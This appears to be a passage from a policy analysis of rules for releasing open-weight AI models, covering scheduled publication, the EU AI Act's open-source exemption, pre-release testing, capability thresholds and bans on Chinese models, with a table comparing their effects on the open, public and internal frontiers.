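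The open version would also have to be nearly as good as the product. A score 3 points lower on Epoch's index would equal about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so the delay would have to be that much shorter to have the same effect.

Safety tests would make it difficult to publish the weights of Fable 5 in particular. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, and would then have Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic would have to spend time training a less dangerous version, which might also be weaker at ordinary programming. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish while posing no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

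The effect of a mandatory publication rule on the public frontier depends on when the waiting period begins. If it begins when a model goes on sale, customers already have the capability, and the open version changes only the price and who controls it. Laboratories would not have to publish models they never sell, so the rule would not affect a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. It could also give laboratories a reason to delay sales or sell weaker models.

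If the time limit started with internal use, it would directly cap the release delay. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so a six-month limit would have expired on 24 August. The public could then be at most six months behind that laboratory, except for models that failed the tests, which are often the ones whose absence leaves the public furthest behind. The government would also need reliable reports on models in internal use, which current disclosure rules only partly provide.

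Laboratories would lose some revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic recently released a new model about every 51 days, so after six months each flagship would have about three successors. A free copy of the older flagship would do little damage to sales of the newest model, but much more to sales of cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, whose performance OpenAI compares with that of year-old flagships.

Published weights would also make distillation easier for other developers. Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning to make copying harder, but anyone running the weights could read it. Chinese developers would have a better, though older, teacher model, and might narrow the lead that the antitrust protection was supposed to preserve. The protection may also reduce competition between the laboratories that cooperate, and if the delay is long, the open releases would do little to make up for that.

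### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act treats open models less strictly than closed ones, unless they are among the most capable. Developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

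The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses at a time. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and developers often train large models on more than that.

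Washington's August framework covers the most capable closed models but leaves out open-weight ones, at least until there is a breakthrough in one of them. The European rule, by contrast, lets developers publish the weights of a systemic-risk model but still requires them to reduce its risks, which may be hard after release. It also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but a Chinese developer with no European business has little to lose by ignoring it.

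### How each rule would change the frontiers

| Option | Open frontier | Public frontier | Internal frontier | Can one country enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Keeps trailing closed models by months | Little direct change | Little direct change | Nothing to enforce |
| Tests before release | Later by however long tests and repairs take | Later if closed models wait too | Little change, so the public may be further behind | Only on developers under its law |
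| A capability threshold for open release | Stops at the threshold for the dangerous ability | Little change if closed models stay on sale | Little change | Only on developers under its law |
| A ban on using Chinese open models | Falls for Americans, unchanged elsewhere | Little change while closed models lead | Uncertain effect through laboratories' revenue | Mostly, for hosting companies and large businesses |
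| Scheduled release | Rises if the delay is shorter than the current lag | Rises only if the clock can start before a sale | Might slow if laboratories lose revenue | Yes, for laboratories that want the antitrust protection |

By Raschka's December count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a ban on Chinese models would have set back the open frontier in the United States by roughly that much. The setback would probably have been larger in July, before Meta and Amazon published their models. Companies would also have had to replace models they already relied on. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reports that open-weight models processed 54% of the tokens on the developer platform Vercel's AI Gateway on 25 August, and that several Chinese models drove the growth.

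The government could enforce such a ban more easily on large models than on small ones. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 rely on a hosting company, which regulators can inspect and fine, though attackers could rent a banned model from a host abroad. A small model can run on a private computer, and nobody can reliably find every copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

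A capability threshold has a different weakness, which is that foreign developers can still cross it. If American law had forbidden open models that write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, Meta and Amazon would have had to comply, but GLM-5.3 would still have reached that level on one test by the end of August. The law would then have kept American open models below a level already available from China, with little safety benefit. A threshold that rises with the best available model avoids this problem, but each foreign release would loosen it. The argument for a threshold is stronger for biology if no open model has yet crossed it, because the first release to do so would add the most risk.

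Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of security checks, which is a small sign that Chinese developers will sometimes delay a release for safety. But that delay was voluntary and much shorter than most of these proposals would need.
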